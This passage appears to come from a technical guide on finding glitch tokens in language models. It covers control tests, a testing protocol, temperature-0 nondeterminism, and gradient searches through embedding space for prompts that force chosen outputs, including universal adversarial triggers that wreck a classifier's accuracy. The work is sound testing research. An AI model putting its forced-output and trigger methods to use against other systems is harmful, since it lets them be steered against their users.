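| GPT-2 XL | 49% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-J | 80% | 0% | 0% |

In GPT-2 small, a single failure is weak evidence that a candidate is a glitch token. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are glitch tokens and fail as often as the anomalous tokens did, while the other 950 fail as often as ordinary words. About 39 glitch tokens and 171 normal tokens would then fail, so only 19% of the failures would be glitch tokens. With GPT-2 XL's failure rates, the figure would be 57%. A single failure is much stronger evidence in GPT-J, because none of the 200 control strings failed there, so the true failure rate on such strings is probably below 1.5%.

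Neither control group covers normal tokens that are only part of a word, which are a common source of false alarms. Rumbelow and Watkins classed 241 of their 374 problematic tokens as "merely confused". Many of these are fragments, such as 'ignty', which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty", and 'ysics', which it repeated as "physics". The model has evidently learned which words these fragments belong to and completes them. A better control group would include fragments with ordinary geometric scores.

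### Spelling and counting

Li and colleagues' prompts for repetition, spelling and counting contain worked examples for 'Hello', '215' and a string of punctuation marks. They also include the start of the answer, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string". In the spelling task, the model has to put hyphens between the letters.

The spelling task can detect problems that repetition misses, because a model might copy a token perfectly and still be unable to spell it. The model receives the token as a single vector with no letters in it, so it can spell the token only if it has learned the letters from other text.

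Models also fail these tests on well-known words. GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", apparently mixing in the word "hyphens" from the request. Llama 2 13B Chat repeated "wurden", a common German verb form, as "werden". GPT-4 declined to repeat a slur, which suggests that it recognised the word.

Because one failure is enough to make a token a glitch token, the errors of all three tasks add up. If a normal token has a 2% chance of failing repetition, 5% for spelling and 10% for counting, and the errors are independent, its chance of counting as a glitch token is

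$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 16\%.$$

Reporting the three tasks separately would avoid this problem. A tester who wants one result per token should rely mainly on repetition.

### Measuring the token's probability

Land and Bartolo measure the probability the model gives the candidate token instead of judging what it writes. They use three prompts that also work on models without instruction training. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows it copying the token 19 times. In the second, an assistant is asked to explain the meaning of a phrase, after an example in which the answer starts by quoting the phrase. The third contains the token several times in a row and a statement that the repetition continues indefinitely.

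After each prompt, the model generates three tokens at temperature 0. If $p_{q,s}(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ at step $s$ after prompt $q$, the result is

$$P(t) = \max_{q}\; \max_{s}\; p_{q,s}(t),$$

and the token is confirmed as under-trained if $P(t) < 0.01$.

Suppose the highest probabilities after the three prompts are 0.1%, 0.3% and 4%. The test does not confirm the token, although the model would almost certainly write something else every time. The test is therefore strict about which tokens it confirms. It also gives the model 19 copies of the token, which is far more help than a model gets in normal use. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens the test does not confirm still cause incorrect behaviour.

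The test can also give false alarms. It flags tokens that the model has often read but never had to write, and it can flag foreign words if the model keeps translating them into English. Because it checks for the token rather than the string, it also flags a token if the model always writes the same text using shorter tokens, even though a user would notice nothing wrong.

The test needs the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for closed models. For these models, Land and Bartolo ask the model to reformat a list of passwords in Python code and copy every password exactly. Many of the passwords have a label in front of the candidate string, such as "llama2:". The label identifies the string's source and keeps the password from starting with a space, which models often drop after a quotation mark even when the token is normal. One prompt can test several strings, and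 a tester can mix in ordinary ones as controls.

With this prompt, every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many candidates taken from open models with the same tokenizer. Some then could not tell their incorrect copies from the originals. Claude 2.1 failed on some strings from the Claude 2 tokenizer, but none of these strings affected the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer.

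### Kinds of abnormal answer

The GPT-3 model davinci-instruct-beta failed in many different ways:

| Kind of answer | Requested string | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Various | "I can't hear you." |
| Unrelated word | ' DevOnline' | "dog" |
| Another anomalous token | 'EStreamFrame' | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Insult | 'StreamerBot' | "You're a jerk." |
| Spelling out another word | 'oreAndOnline' | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |

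The most common substitute by far was ' newcom', which Rumbelow and Watkins estimate appeared in about 15% of their many thousands of completions. The models repeat ' newcom' without difficulty when asked. The strings 'slaught', 'senal' and 'volunte' also recurred, but less often. All four look like fragments of longer words ("newcomer", "slaughter", "arsenal" and "volunteer"). GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of a bias toward ' newcom', and GPT-3's embeddings were not public, so the cause remains unknown. When a model gives the same wrong answer for many different strings, we can learn little about any one of them from that answer.

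When a model repeats only part of a string, the point where it stops can reveal a new candidate token. Many anomalous tokens contain others. For example, 'rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint' contains 'cloneembedreportprint', which contains 'embedreportprint'. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat such strings, it sometimes copied the beginning and stopped where another anomalous token started.

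Li and colleagues sorted the failures of seven models into five types:

- A spelling mistake is an answer that is nearly right.
- Incapacity means that the model says it can't do the task.
- A hallucinatory completion is unrelated to the string.
- Question repetition means that the model repeats part of the prompt or asks what the string is.
- Random characters are arbitrary symbols given in response to a token that contains no letters.

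For the repetition task, the failures were divided as follows:

| Model | Spelling mistake | Incapacity | Hallucinatory completion | Question repetition | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 12.8% | 0% | 9.7% | 24.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.1% | 0% | 1.5% | 16.2% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 23.9% | 72.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 27.3% | 0% | 15.5% | 27.5% | 29.7% |
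| Llama 2 13B Chat | 14.1% | 0% | 10.7% | 25.7% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 10.5% | 0% | 14.3% | 27.8% | 47.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 21.1% | 0% | 15.2% | 25.0% | 38.6% |

On the spelling task, spelling mistakes were more common, at 26% to 47% of failures. On the length task, every failure counted as a hallucinatory completion only because Li and colleagues put all wrong numbers in that category.

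The frequencies depend heavily on the vocabulary and the prompt. Random characters can occur only with tokens that have no letters, and tokens of ordinary punctuation and symbols account for 48% of GPT-4's glitch tokens but 5% of Llama 2 7B Chat's. Although davinci-instruct-beta often evaded the request, incapacity is almost absent, probably because Li and colleagues began the answer with "Of course!", which makes it hard for a model to continue with a refusal. A tester interested in evasion should let the model write the whole answer.

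The five types also don't include insults, which Li and colleagues discuss separately. In one example they report, text-davinci-003 produced an insult at temperature 0 after a token made of question marks and hyphens.

They also found that, with no limit on length, answers to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens. An unusually long answer to a request for a single string is a convenient warning sign because length is easy to measure.

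### Running the prompt without the token

People can read elaborate meanings into strange answers that the prompt alone could easily have produced. For example, in the comments on Rumbelow and Watkins's technical follow-up, a reader gave text-davinci-003 a list of glitch tokens and described them as a coded language that a being had invented to express its internal state and objectives. When the reader asked what the being thought of itself, the model answered that the being probably thought highly of itself and had ambitious goals.

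The reader suspected that the word "being" had suggested this, so he replaced it with "something" and asked for a sentence in the language and its translation. The model described a powerful entity that could distribute its own code across the universe. In a third version, he said only that the list might be a coded language, and one answer was "The time has come to activate the plan."

Another commenter suggested replacing the glitch tokens with random strings or normal tokens. The reader instead ran the second prompt with no list, and the model wrote that it was "a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential". The grandiose tone and theme had come from the prompt. The tokens did affect the wording, since the earlier answer contained pieces of them, such as "externalActionCode".

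The control covered only the second prompt, and the reader reported a single answer. Leaving out the list also changed the task, because the model then had to invent a language from nothing. Replacing the glitch tokens with the same number of normal ones, as the other commenter proposed, would have been a closer comparison.

Another experiment in the same thread is more convincing. The reader asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with each glitch token. For ' SolidGoldMagikarp', it listed "disperse", "allocate", "circulate" and other near-synonyms of "distribute", the word ChatGPT wrote when asked to repeat the token. Nothing in the prompt suggested that meaning, yet it appeared in both models' answers. For 'gmaxwell', the username of someone involved with Bitcoin, text-davinci-003 listed terms like "cryptocurrency" and "blockchain". The model had evidently learned something about that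 token, so a glitch token isn't necessarily meaningless to the model.

### Different answers at temperature 0

At temperature 0, the same prompt should always get the same answer. But when asked to repeat ' guiActiveUn', davinci-instruct-beta answered "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana". Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that small rounding errors were responsible. They reasoned that if the model has no clear way to respond to a token, several continuations may have almost equal scores, and a tiny error can then change which one scores highest.

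Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding errors can make a sum depend on the order of additions. For example, a computer gives 0 for $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ but 0.1 for $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$. A common explanation for why the order would change from one run to the next is that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects that explanation for language models. Running the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time. But a server processes requests together in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which can change the result.

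To measure the effect, the researchers asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

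The other half of the guess, about nearly equal scores, also has support. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times on open models in batches of two to sixteen. The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the formula for probabilities. If $s_k$ is the score of token $k$ and the other scores stay fixed,

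$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial s_k} = p_k(1 - p_k).$$

An error of 0.01 in the score therefore changes a probability of 50% by about 0.25 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about 0.01 points.

Rumbelow and Watkins's guess was therefore sound but left out batch size. Nobody has shown that this is what happened in davinci-instruct-beta, though, because OpenAI has not published the model's weights or the details of its servers.

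Answers can vary even when the prompt contains no glitch token. The question about Feynman contained nothing unusual, but a 1,000-token answer has many points where two continuations could be nearly tied. But when a model is asked to repeat an ordinary word, the right token should have a probability close to 1. If the model is asked to repeat a string and its answers already differ at the first word, it is probably uncertain about that string.

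Testers of open models can avoid the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program that runs open models. *LLM-42* (2026) finds that this approach slows a server down substantially, but speed matters less in a test of a few thousand short prompts. However, when every run gives the same answer, a tester can't see from the answers whether two tokens had nearly equal probabilities. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how unstable an answer is, so a tester should record the two highest probabilities.

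With a closed model, the only option is to repeat the prompt. If an alternative answer appears 20% of the time, the chance of not seeing it is $0.8^5$, or 33%, in five runs and 3.5% in 15 runs. Li and colleagues ran each experiment five times, which is enough to find the most common answer but not to list all the others.

### A test protocol

1. Write down the model, its version, the date and the settings. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within about ten days of the first report on ' SolidGoldMagikarp', and the model then repeated the strings normally.
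2. Encode the complete prompt and check that it contains the intended token.
3. Choose at least 50 control tokens from the same vocabulary. They should have ordinary geometric scores and resemble the candidates in length and type, including word fragments and code names.
4. Add a version of each candidate string that splits into several normal tokens. Removing the space from ' SolidGoldMagikarp' is not a safe way to do this, because the rest of the string contains 'GoldMagikarp', another anomalous token.
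5. Ask for each string in several wordings and with both kinds of quotation mark. For a model without instruction training, use examples of copying instead.
6. Run every prompt at temperature 0, at least five times on a closed model and 15 times if the variety of answers matters. On an open model, use a deterministic mode and record the probability of the right token and the two highest probabilities.
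7. Fix the rules for judging before reading the answers. Ignore missing leading spaces, and count completed fragments, translations and refusals separately from other failures.
8. Keep the candidates that fail more often than 95% of the controls, then test them again with new wordings. A false-alarm rate of 5% would let through about 50 of 1,000 normal tokens in the first round.
9. Before interpreting a striking answer, run the same prompt with a normal token in place of the candidate, and once more with nothing in its place.

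## Optimising whole prompts through embedding space

The tests described so far start from a token and record what the model does with it. A tester can also choose an output first and then search for a prompt that produces it. Rumbelow and Watkins were building a tool for this when they came across the odd tokens.

Suppose we want GPT-2 to output the token ' 74'. Its vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token prompts, far too many to try, so the search uses the embeddings to identify changes to a prompt that are likely to help.

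### From a chosen output back to a prompt

Rumbelow and Watkins took the idea from research on image classifiers. Researchers start with a random image and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until the classifier's score for, say, "goldfish" is as high as possible. If the resulting image shows only water, the classifier has learned to detect the places where goldfish live. Similarly, a prompt that makes a word as probable as possible could reveal what a language model associates with that word.

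A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is no token slightly to one side of ' six'. The embeddings of tokens do lie in a continuous space, though, so the search can take place there:

1. Put vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ where the prompt's input embeddings would normally go.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these vectors. The loss is the negative log probability of the target, and the model's own weights stay fixed.
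3. Move the vectors a short way against the gradient, and repeat the last two steps many times.
4. Replace each vector with the nearest token, which gives a prompt that someone can type.

Most of embedding space lies between tokens, and a solution there is no use as a prompt. The search therefore also penalises distance from real tokens. A generic objective of this kind (my notation, not a copy of the authors' code) is

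$$J(x_1, \dots, x_n) = -\log P(t \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_k \|x_i - e_k\|^2,$$

where $t$ is the target token, $e_k$ is the input embedding of token $k$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

According to a comment by Rumbelow, the search starts from cluster centres or points close to the target, keeps every vector at length 1, and penalises distance from the nearest real token. (She wrote that they maximise the negative log probability, but she must have meant "minimise".) For an output of several tokens, the program optimises the average probability of the target tokens at their positions, which takes much longer.

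A reader adapted the method to change only some of the tokens in an existing text. Starting from a paragraph about COVID, the program changed only a few tokens to give ' 74' a probability above 99.5% as the next token. The new paragraph began "typical people infected Majesty the virus will experience mild to moderate 74 illness". The program had put ' 74' into the text, so GPT-2 was probably repeating it, at least in part. When the reader penalised repetition, the task became much harder.

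### When the nearest token is the wrong one

Replacing the vectors with tokens can ruin a good solution. The five invented tokens from the first section can illustrate this, with a prompt of one token and the target ' seven'. Suppose that a vector at $(x, y)$ gives the loss

$$L(x, y) = 0.1 + 0.5\,(3x + 2y - 35)^2.$$

The loss is lowest along the line $3x + 2y = 35$, where ' seven' has a probability of 90%. Starting from (6, 5), one of the two cluster centres found earlier, gradient descent without a penalty ends on this line at about (7.6, 6.1).

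| Token | Position | Distance from (7.6, 6.1) | Probability of ' seven' |
|---|---|---|---|
| ' zxq' | (6, 7) | 1.9 | 1% |
| ' six' | (9, 4) | 2.5 | 90% |
| ' two' | (3, 4) | 5.1 | 0% |
| ' dog' | (9, 12) | 6.1 | 0% |
| ' cat' | (3, 12) | 7.5 | 12% |

The nearest token is ' zxq', and replacing the vector with it reduces the probability from 90% to 1%. The right choice, ' six', is only slightly further away.

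Adding a penalty with $\gamma = 1$ doesn't help this search. The search settles at (6.6, 7.4), where the probability is still 84%, but the nearest token is still ' zxq'. The penalised objective is lowest exactly at ' six', and a search that starts at (8, 4) reaches it. This may be why Rumbelow starts some searches close to the target, since ' seven' should have an embedding near ' six'.

The problem is likely to be worse in a real model. With ten vectors of 768 numbers, the search can adjust 7,680 numbers to make one token probable, so there should be a great many solutions, few of which correspond to sensible text. *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the loss almost always falls close to zero when there are this many numbers to adjust.

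In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained continuous prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. During training, they also penalised each prompt's distance from a text unrelated to the task. They used 62 such texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and some random sentences.

On the film reviews, average accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%. When Khashabi and colleagues replaced the vectors with their nearest tokens, they recovered the unrelated text almost word for word, with an overlap score of 98%. On the hardest task, accuracy fell from 88% to 86% and the overlap was 86%. A continuous prompt can therefore do one task while its nearest tokens describe another, so keeping vectors close to real tokens doesn't guarantee that those tokens will work. They started each search at the unrelated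 text, which made it easier to stay nearby, but the accuracy shows that good solutions exist near that text.

### Computing the gradient at real tokens

An obvious remedy is to replace the vectors with tokens after every step instead of only at the end, but this can leave the search stuck. In the example, the search moves immediately to ' zxq' and stays there. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next step leads from ' zxq' to (6.9, 7.6). The nearest token is still ' zxq', so the replacement undoes the step.

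Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this by keeping two versions of the prompt. One is continuous, and the other consists of the tokens nearest to it. They compute the gradient at the real tokens but apply it to the continuous version:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\, \nabla L(\mathrm{Proj}(x)),$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}(x)$ is the embedding of the token nearest to $x$. The loss always describes a prompt that someone could type, and small steps add up instead of being lost.

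In the example, the continuous version starts at (6, 5). The nearest token is ' zxq', where the gradient is (−9, −6), so each step adds (0.9, 0.6). After four steps the continuous version is at (9.6, 7.4), which is closer to ' six' than to ' zxq'. The gradient at ' six' is zero, so the continuous version stops moving. It ends 3.5 away from ' six', farther than the failed solution was from ' zxq', but this doesn't matter because the method never relies on the loss at points between tokens.

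The starting point still matters. If the continuous version starts at ' zxq', it moves back and forth forever along a line on which ' six' is never the nearest token. Wen and colleagues ran their method from five starting points and kept the prompt with the lowest loss, which improved the results somewhat.

They mainly tested the method on images. They searched for eight-token descriptions of a picture, fed them to an image generator and measured how similar the new picture was to the original. On one collection of images, their method scored 0.697 and the version that replaces the vectors after every step scored 0.689. The learning rates provide more convincing evidence. Their method worked with rates from 0.001 to 100, while the other version did little better than a random prompt at low rates, as it would if each replacement undoes the step before it. A purely continuous prompt scored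 only 0.408, even though the generator and the model used for the search have the same text encoder.

The prompts mix real words with junk. One prompt, "translucent abyss assaulted surfing featured regrann nbappinterest", produced a picture of a surfer inside a wave. Wen and colleagues found that "assaulted" and "nbappinterest" were unnecessary but "regrann" was essential to a coherent picture, so how strange a token looks is a poor guide to whether it matters.

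### Triggers found since 2019

Rumbelow and Watkins learned from a commenter that researchers had been optimising strings of tokens for years. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for short strings that push a model towards a particular answer whatever text they are attached to. In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a trigger reduced accuracy on the pairs where one does follow from 89.94% to 0.55%. The triggers also worked on models other than the ones used to find them.

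Searches of this kind usually stay with real tokens and change one at a time. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of the current token $c$, replacing $c$ with token $t$ should change the loss by about

$$g \cdot (e_t - e_c).$$

GlitchMiner uses the same linear estimate for entropy. It computes this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, runs the model on some of the most promising replacements, and keeps the best.

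The optimised prompts are often easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) cites "zoning tapping fiennes" from the earlier work and tries to find triggers that read more naturally.

Prompts can also be optimised to activate features inside a model instead of to produce a particular output. *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature* describes a search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature, with a penalty for text that isn't fluent. For a feature related to legalisation, the first attempt produced a mostly readable prompt that activated it more strongly than anything in 3 million tokens of ordinary text. The experimenters had to make the fluency penalty very weak to activate two unrelated features at once.

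### What the tokens in an optimised prompt do

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analysed optimised prompts in six models. They let each model continue phrases from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuation. One such prompt for Pythia 6.9B was "fecture Phoenix Latinoamous]], effectively", which the model continued with "making it the largest city in Arizona."

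They first removed tokens one by one as long as the continuation stayed the same. They did the same with the original Wikipedia phrases, which were about 39 tokens long. The last column counts only removals among the last ten tokens of these phrases, so the lengths are comparable.

| Model | Optimised prompts | Could be shortened | Wikipedia phrases that could be shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 95% |
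| Pythia 6.9B | 208 | 73% | 95% |
| Pythia 12B | 129 | 86% | 99% |
| OLMo 1B | 500 | 60% | 97% |
| OLMo 7B | 115 | 60% | 98% |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 104 | 27% | 90% |

In Pythia 6.9B, about a fifth of the tokens in the optimised prompts could be removed without effect. Digits, punctuation, fragments of code and similar items made up 47% of the removed tokens but 24% of the rest. The search has to fill ten positions, so some unnecessary tokens are to be expected.

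The last token almost never belonged to this group. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens within the optimised prompts never occur in the Pile, Pythia's training data. But the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token form a pair that is about as common as pairs in normal text. In the example, " effectively" leads naturally to "making".

To find out what the remaining tokens do, Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each one with 10,000 common tokens. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of substitutes was 303 but the median was 15, so a minority of tokens were fillers that had to be there but could be replaced by almost anything. When a token had few substitutes, they were usually related to it, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Sometimes a replacement changed the continuation predictably. When "Toronto"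 replaced "Phoenix", the model called it the largest city in Canada.

The order of the tokens matters too. Shuffling all but the last token of an optimised prompt destroyed nearly all resemblance to the original continuation.

Wikipedia phrases behaved similarly. They also contained both fillers and key tokens, though their last token was even harder to remove. This is good evidence that optimised prompts exploit the model's normal way of processing text. However, the largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, and all the prompts came from one search algorithm.

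Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, reached a similar conclusion about influence with a different measure. They sampled continuations $d_1, \dots, d_n$ from a prompt $p$, removed token $i$ to get $p_{-i}$, and computed how much less probable the continuations became:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[\log P(d_j \mid p) - \log P(d_j \mid p_{-i})\big].$$

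In a small model trained on children's stories, the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." scored highest at the full stop, at 14.8. An optimised prompt with the same effect was a jumble of words like "Bee", "Squeak" and "Bananas". It also scored highest at the full stop, at 16.2, and its next highest score was 2.8.

Melamed and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones using the models' activations at the last token. But when they set the most distinctive activations to zero, the models' predictions for both kinds of prompt usually changed by similar amounts. The classifier's success therefore doesn't establish that optimised prompts depend on a separate mechanism.

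### Random strings as a baseline

*Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that an optimised string of gibberish is special just because it improves a model's performance. The paper studies separators, the short strings placed between a text and the model's answer in a classification task, and draws them at random from the vocabulary.

Across nine tasks and eight models, random separators had an average relative improvement of 12% over strong human-written baselines. They came within 1% of methods in which language models write and improve the prompts. A single random separator had a better than 40% chance of beating the human-written ones. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of five does so is $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. An optimiser that tries hundreds of strings should therefore beat the human-written separators even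 if its gradients are useless. The fair comparison is between its result and the best of an equal number of random strings.

This baseline matters more for classification tasks, which have only a few possible answers, because many strings can shift the balance between them. A random string is very unlikely to give ' 74' a probability above 99.5%, so the COVID paragraph shows that the search had an effect even without the baseline. The search still needs to be tested with ' 74' banned from the prompt, because anyone could have thought of including it.

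### Do optimised prompts contain glitch tokens?

Token ranking finds single tokens that a model may handle badly in almost any prompt, whereas optimisation finds combinations of tokens, which can all be ordinary ones like ' Majesty' and ' 74'. The two methods could still find some of the same tokens if optimisers tended to select under-trained ones.

Melamed and colleagues found that optimised prompts contained more rare tokens than natural prompts did in the two models whose training data they could check. They think some of these tokens may be under-trained and so give the optimiser a stronger signal.

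A simpler explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a program that draws on the whole vocabulary will pick many rare ones even if it has no preference for them. Melamed and colleagues measured how evenly the prompts use different tokens, on a scale where 1 means every token is equally common. For Pythia 1.4B, optimised prompts scored 0.93 and natural prompts 0.80, which fits this explanation. Comparing the optimised prompts with random strings would help to distinguish the two explanations.

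The geometry also suggests that ranking tokens by the linear estimate does not favour those near the centroid. A token's rank depends only on $g \cdot e_t$, whose average over the vocabulary is $g \cdot \mu$, so a token at the centroid gets exactly the average estimate whatever the gradient. Rakotonirina and colleagues' search considers only the 256 top-ranked tokens for each position, out of about 50,000. In a model like GPT-J, where the odd tokens are very close to the centroid, such a search would rarely try them.

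Replacing vectors with their nearest tokens has the opposite bias. When Rumbelow and Watkins listed the nearest neighbours of ' newcom' and a few other tokens, the lists were full of anomalous tokens, and the lists for almost any other token looked similar. An optimiser that uses nearest-token replacement can easily put ' SolidGoldMagikarp' in a prompt just because it was nearby, as ' zxq' was in the example. Before concluding that an odd token in an optimised prompt contributes anything, a tester should try the prompt with that token deleted or swapped for an ordinary one. The tester can also exclude all candidate tokens from the replacement step. Wen and colleagues similarly allowed only tokens from a list of keywords, and their scores rose slightly.

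The methods are more useful together. Land and Bartolo test each token with only three fixed prompts, and another prompt might succeed where those fail. An optimiser can search for one by using the token as its target. The reader who forced ' 74' also got GPT-2 to write ' SolidGoldMagikarp' by inserting the token into a paragraph. When the reader penalised repetition, they found no successful prompt in about an hour of attempts, so GPT-2 can copy the token but may not predict it in any other context.

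## What the method saves over hand search and full sweeps

A tester looking for inputs that make a model misbehave can guess them, test every token in the vocabulary, rank the tokens by position and test the top of the list, or have another language model write the prompts. The four approaches differ in cost, in the access they require and in what they tend to find:

| Approach | Main cost | Access needed | Tends to find |
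|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing by hand | A person's time | A chat window | Habits that appear in everyday use |
| Testing every token | Tens or hundreds of thousands of short prompts | The tokenizer and a way to send prompts in bulk | Every token that fails the chosen test, including many word fragments |
| Ranking by position | Reading the embedding matrices, then a few thousand short prompts | The weights of the model, or of another with the same tokenizer | Tokens the model can't produce |
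| Prompts written by a model | Hundreds or thousands of whole conversations, and a model to judge them | A way to send prompts | Harmful, deceptive or odd responses to ordinary text |

### Guessing by hand

People who use language models every day are more likely to notice a model's habits than a glitch token. *Rare LLM behaviours* is a list that a LessWrong user started and invited others to extend. It includes the tendency of several GPT-5 models to bring up goblins and gremlins, and that of Gemma and Gemini models to treat events in 2026 as fiction. The list has only one entry on glitch tokens, which mostly links to collections elsewhere.

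Anecdotes like these can be hard to reproduce. According to one entry, Gemma 3 27B breaks down when a user says its answer is wrong. The person who compiled the list could reproduce this only by sampling each token from the model's whole vocabulary. Many companies that run the model sample from only something like the 64 most probable tokens, so their users may never see the behaviour.

Typing random strings rarely turns up glitch tokens, since models copied nearly all the nonsense strings in the experiment described earlier. Guessing works better when it starts from known glitch tokens. Soon after the first report on ' SolidGoldMagikarp', a reader found a file on GitHub that contained this username, ' TheNitromeFan' and several others from the list of anomalous tokens. Other names in the file caused similar trouble. When asked about "davidjl123", for example, ChatGPT either stopped early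 or misread the question. The reader didn't need access to any model's weights, but was following up strings that Rumbelow and Watkins had found through embeddings.

### The full sweep of OLMo v1.7

To measure what a ranking saves, someone has to test the whole vocabulary as well. Land and Bartolo did this for OLMo v1.7. They ran their verification prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens, with the usual 1% threshold, and compared the result with a test of only the 993 tokens with the most suspicious embeddings:

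| | Top 2% of ranking | All other tokens | Whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens tested | 993 | 48,582 | 49,575 |
| Confirmed | 175 | 16 | 191 |
| Hit rate | 17.6% | 0.03% | 0.39% |
| Tests per confirmed token | 6 | 3,036 | 260 |

The ranking found 175 of the 191 tokens, or about 92%, with 2% of the tests used in the full sweep. A random sample of the same size, 993 tokens, would have contained about four of the 191. Each test uses three prompts, so the ranking needed 2,979 prompts and the full sweep needed 148,725.

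The paper's main results table gives 178 instead of 175, probably because it uses one of the scores based on the output embeddings. Those scores led to 177 to 179 confirmed tokens, and even 179 would raise the share only to 94%.

It is less clear how far the 92% applies to other models. OLMo v1.7 is a favourable case, because weight decay brings the input embeddings of its unused tokens close to zero. It also has few enough under-trained tokens that most fit into the top 2%, which is probably not true of Qwen1.5 32B.

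The 92% also covers only one kind of failure, in which a model cannot produce a token even after seeing many copies of it. In the repair study described earlier, which also tested spelling and counting, models failed on roughly 12% to 20% of their tokens. Even a perfect ranking that stops at 2% of the vocabulary could contain at most 17% of the failing tokens at the 12% failure rate, and 10% at the 20% rate. Finding all of them requires testing the whole vocabulary.

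A full sweep is often practical. The full sweeps in the GlitchHunter study took about six hours per model on average, and GlitchHunter's clustering reduced that time by about 77%. But the time grows quickly if each token needs more than a few prompts. With twelve wordings and 15 runs of each, testing a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens takes about 9 million prompts, while testing only the top 2% takes about 181,000.

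### The full sweep of GPT-3

Rumbelow and Watkins swept a whole vocabulary in 2023. Without access to the embeddings of GPT-3 or ChatGPT, they couldn't rank the tokens by position in those models, so they narrowed down the vocabulary in three stages:

1. They put each of the 50,257 tokens into a request to repeat it and sent the requests to davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0. A program compared the answers with the tokens, ignoring quotation marks and capitals. A few thousand suspects remained.
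2. They gave ChatGPT the suspects in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list as accurately as possible, which left 374 tokens.
3. They sorted these tokens into 133 that were "truly weird" and 241 that were "merely confused".

Because the second stage used lists, checking 3,000 suspects would take only 60 prompts. But a token that only davinci-instruct-beta mishandled dropped out when ChatGPT copied it correctly. An odd string may also have affected how ChatGPT copied its neighbours on the list.

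The truly weird tokens made ChatGPT stall or write something unrelated, or made davinci-instruct-beta produce something insulting, sinister or bizarre. When asked to repeat 'MpServer', davinci-instruct-beta answered "We are not amused." ChatGPT repeated ' TheNitromeFan' as "182" and ' Smartstocks' as "Followers". A couple of weeks later it repeated ' Smartstocks' as "406", and later still it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

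The merely confused tokens are mostly word fragments. Rumbelow and Watkins list all 241, including 'olkien', 'kefeller', 'chwitz' and 'zsche', which are the ends of Tolkien, Rockefeller, Auschwitz and Nietzsche. They call their definition of "truly weird" somewhat fuzzy, and the list shows why, since it also contains 'ActionCode', 'oreAnd' and 'WithNo', which are pieces of the anomalous tokens 'externalActionCode', 'oreAndOnline' and ' RandomRedditorWithNo'.

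A search for tokens near the centroid would have missed at least some of these. In GPT-2 small, 'enegger' (the end of Schwarzenegger) is the fourth-farthest token from the centroid, so a tester working outwards would reach it almost last. ' petertodd', one of the stranger tokens, is the 74th nearest to the centroid in GPT-J but about average in distance in both GPT-2 models. When asked to repeat ' petertodd', davinci-instruct-beta spelled out a sentence that began "N-O-T-H-I-N-G-I-S-F-A-I-R". We can't tell where either token lies in GPT-3, so they may be less ordinary there.

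It's harder to say how many truly weird tokens the sweep added. Rumbelow and Watkins started with 73 anomalous tokens and eventually listed 141, but they don't say which they found through embeddings and which through the sweep.

### Narrowing the search without the weights

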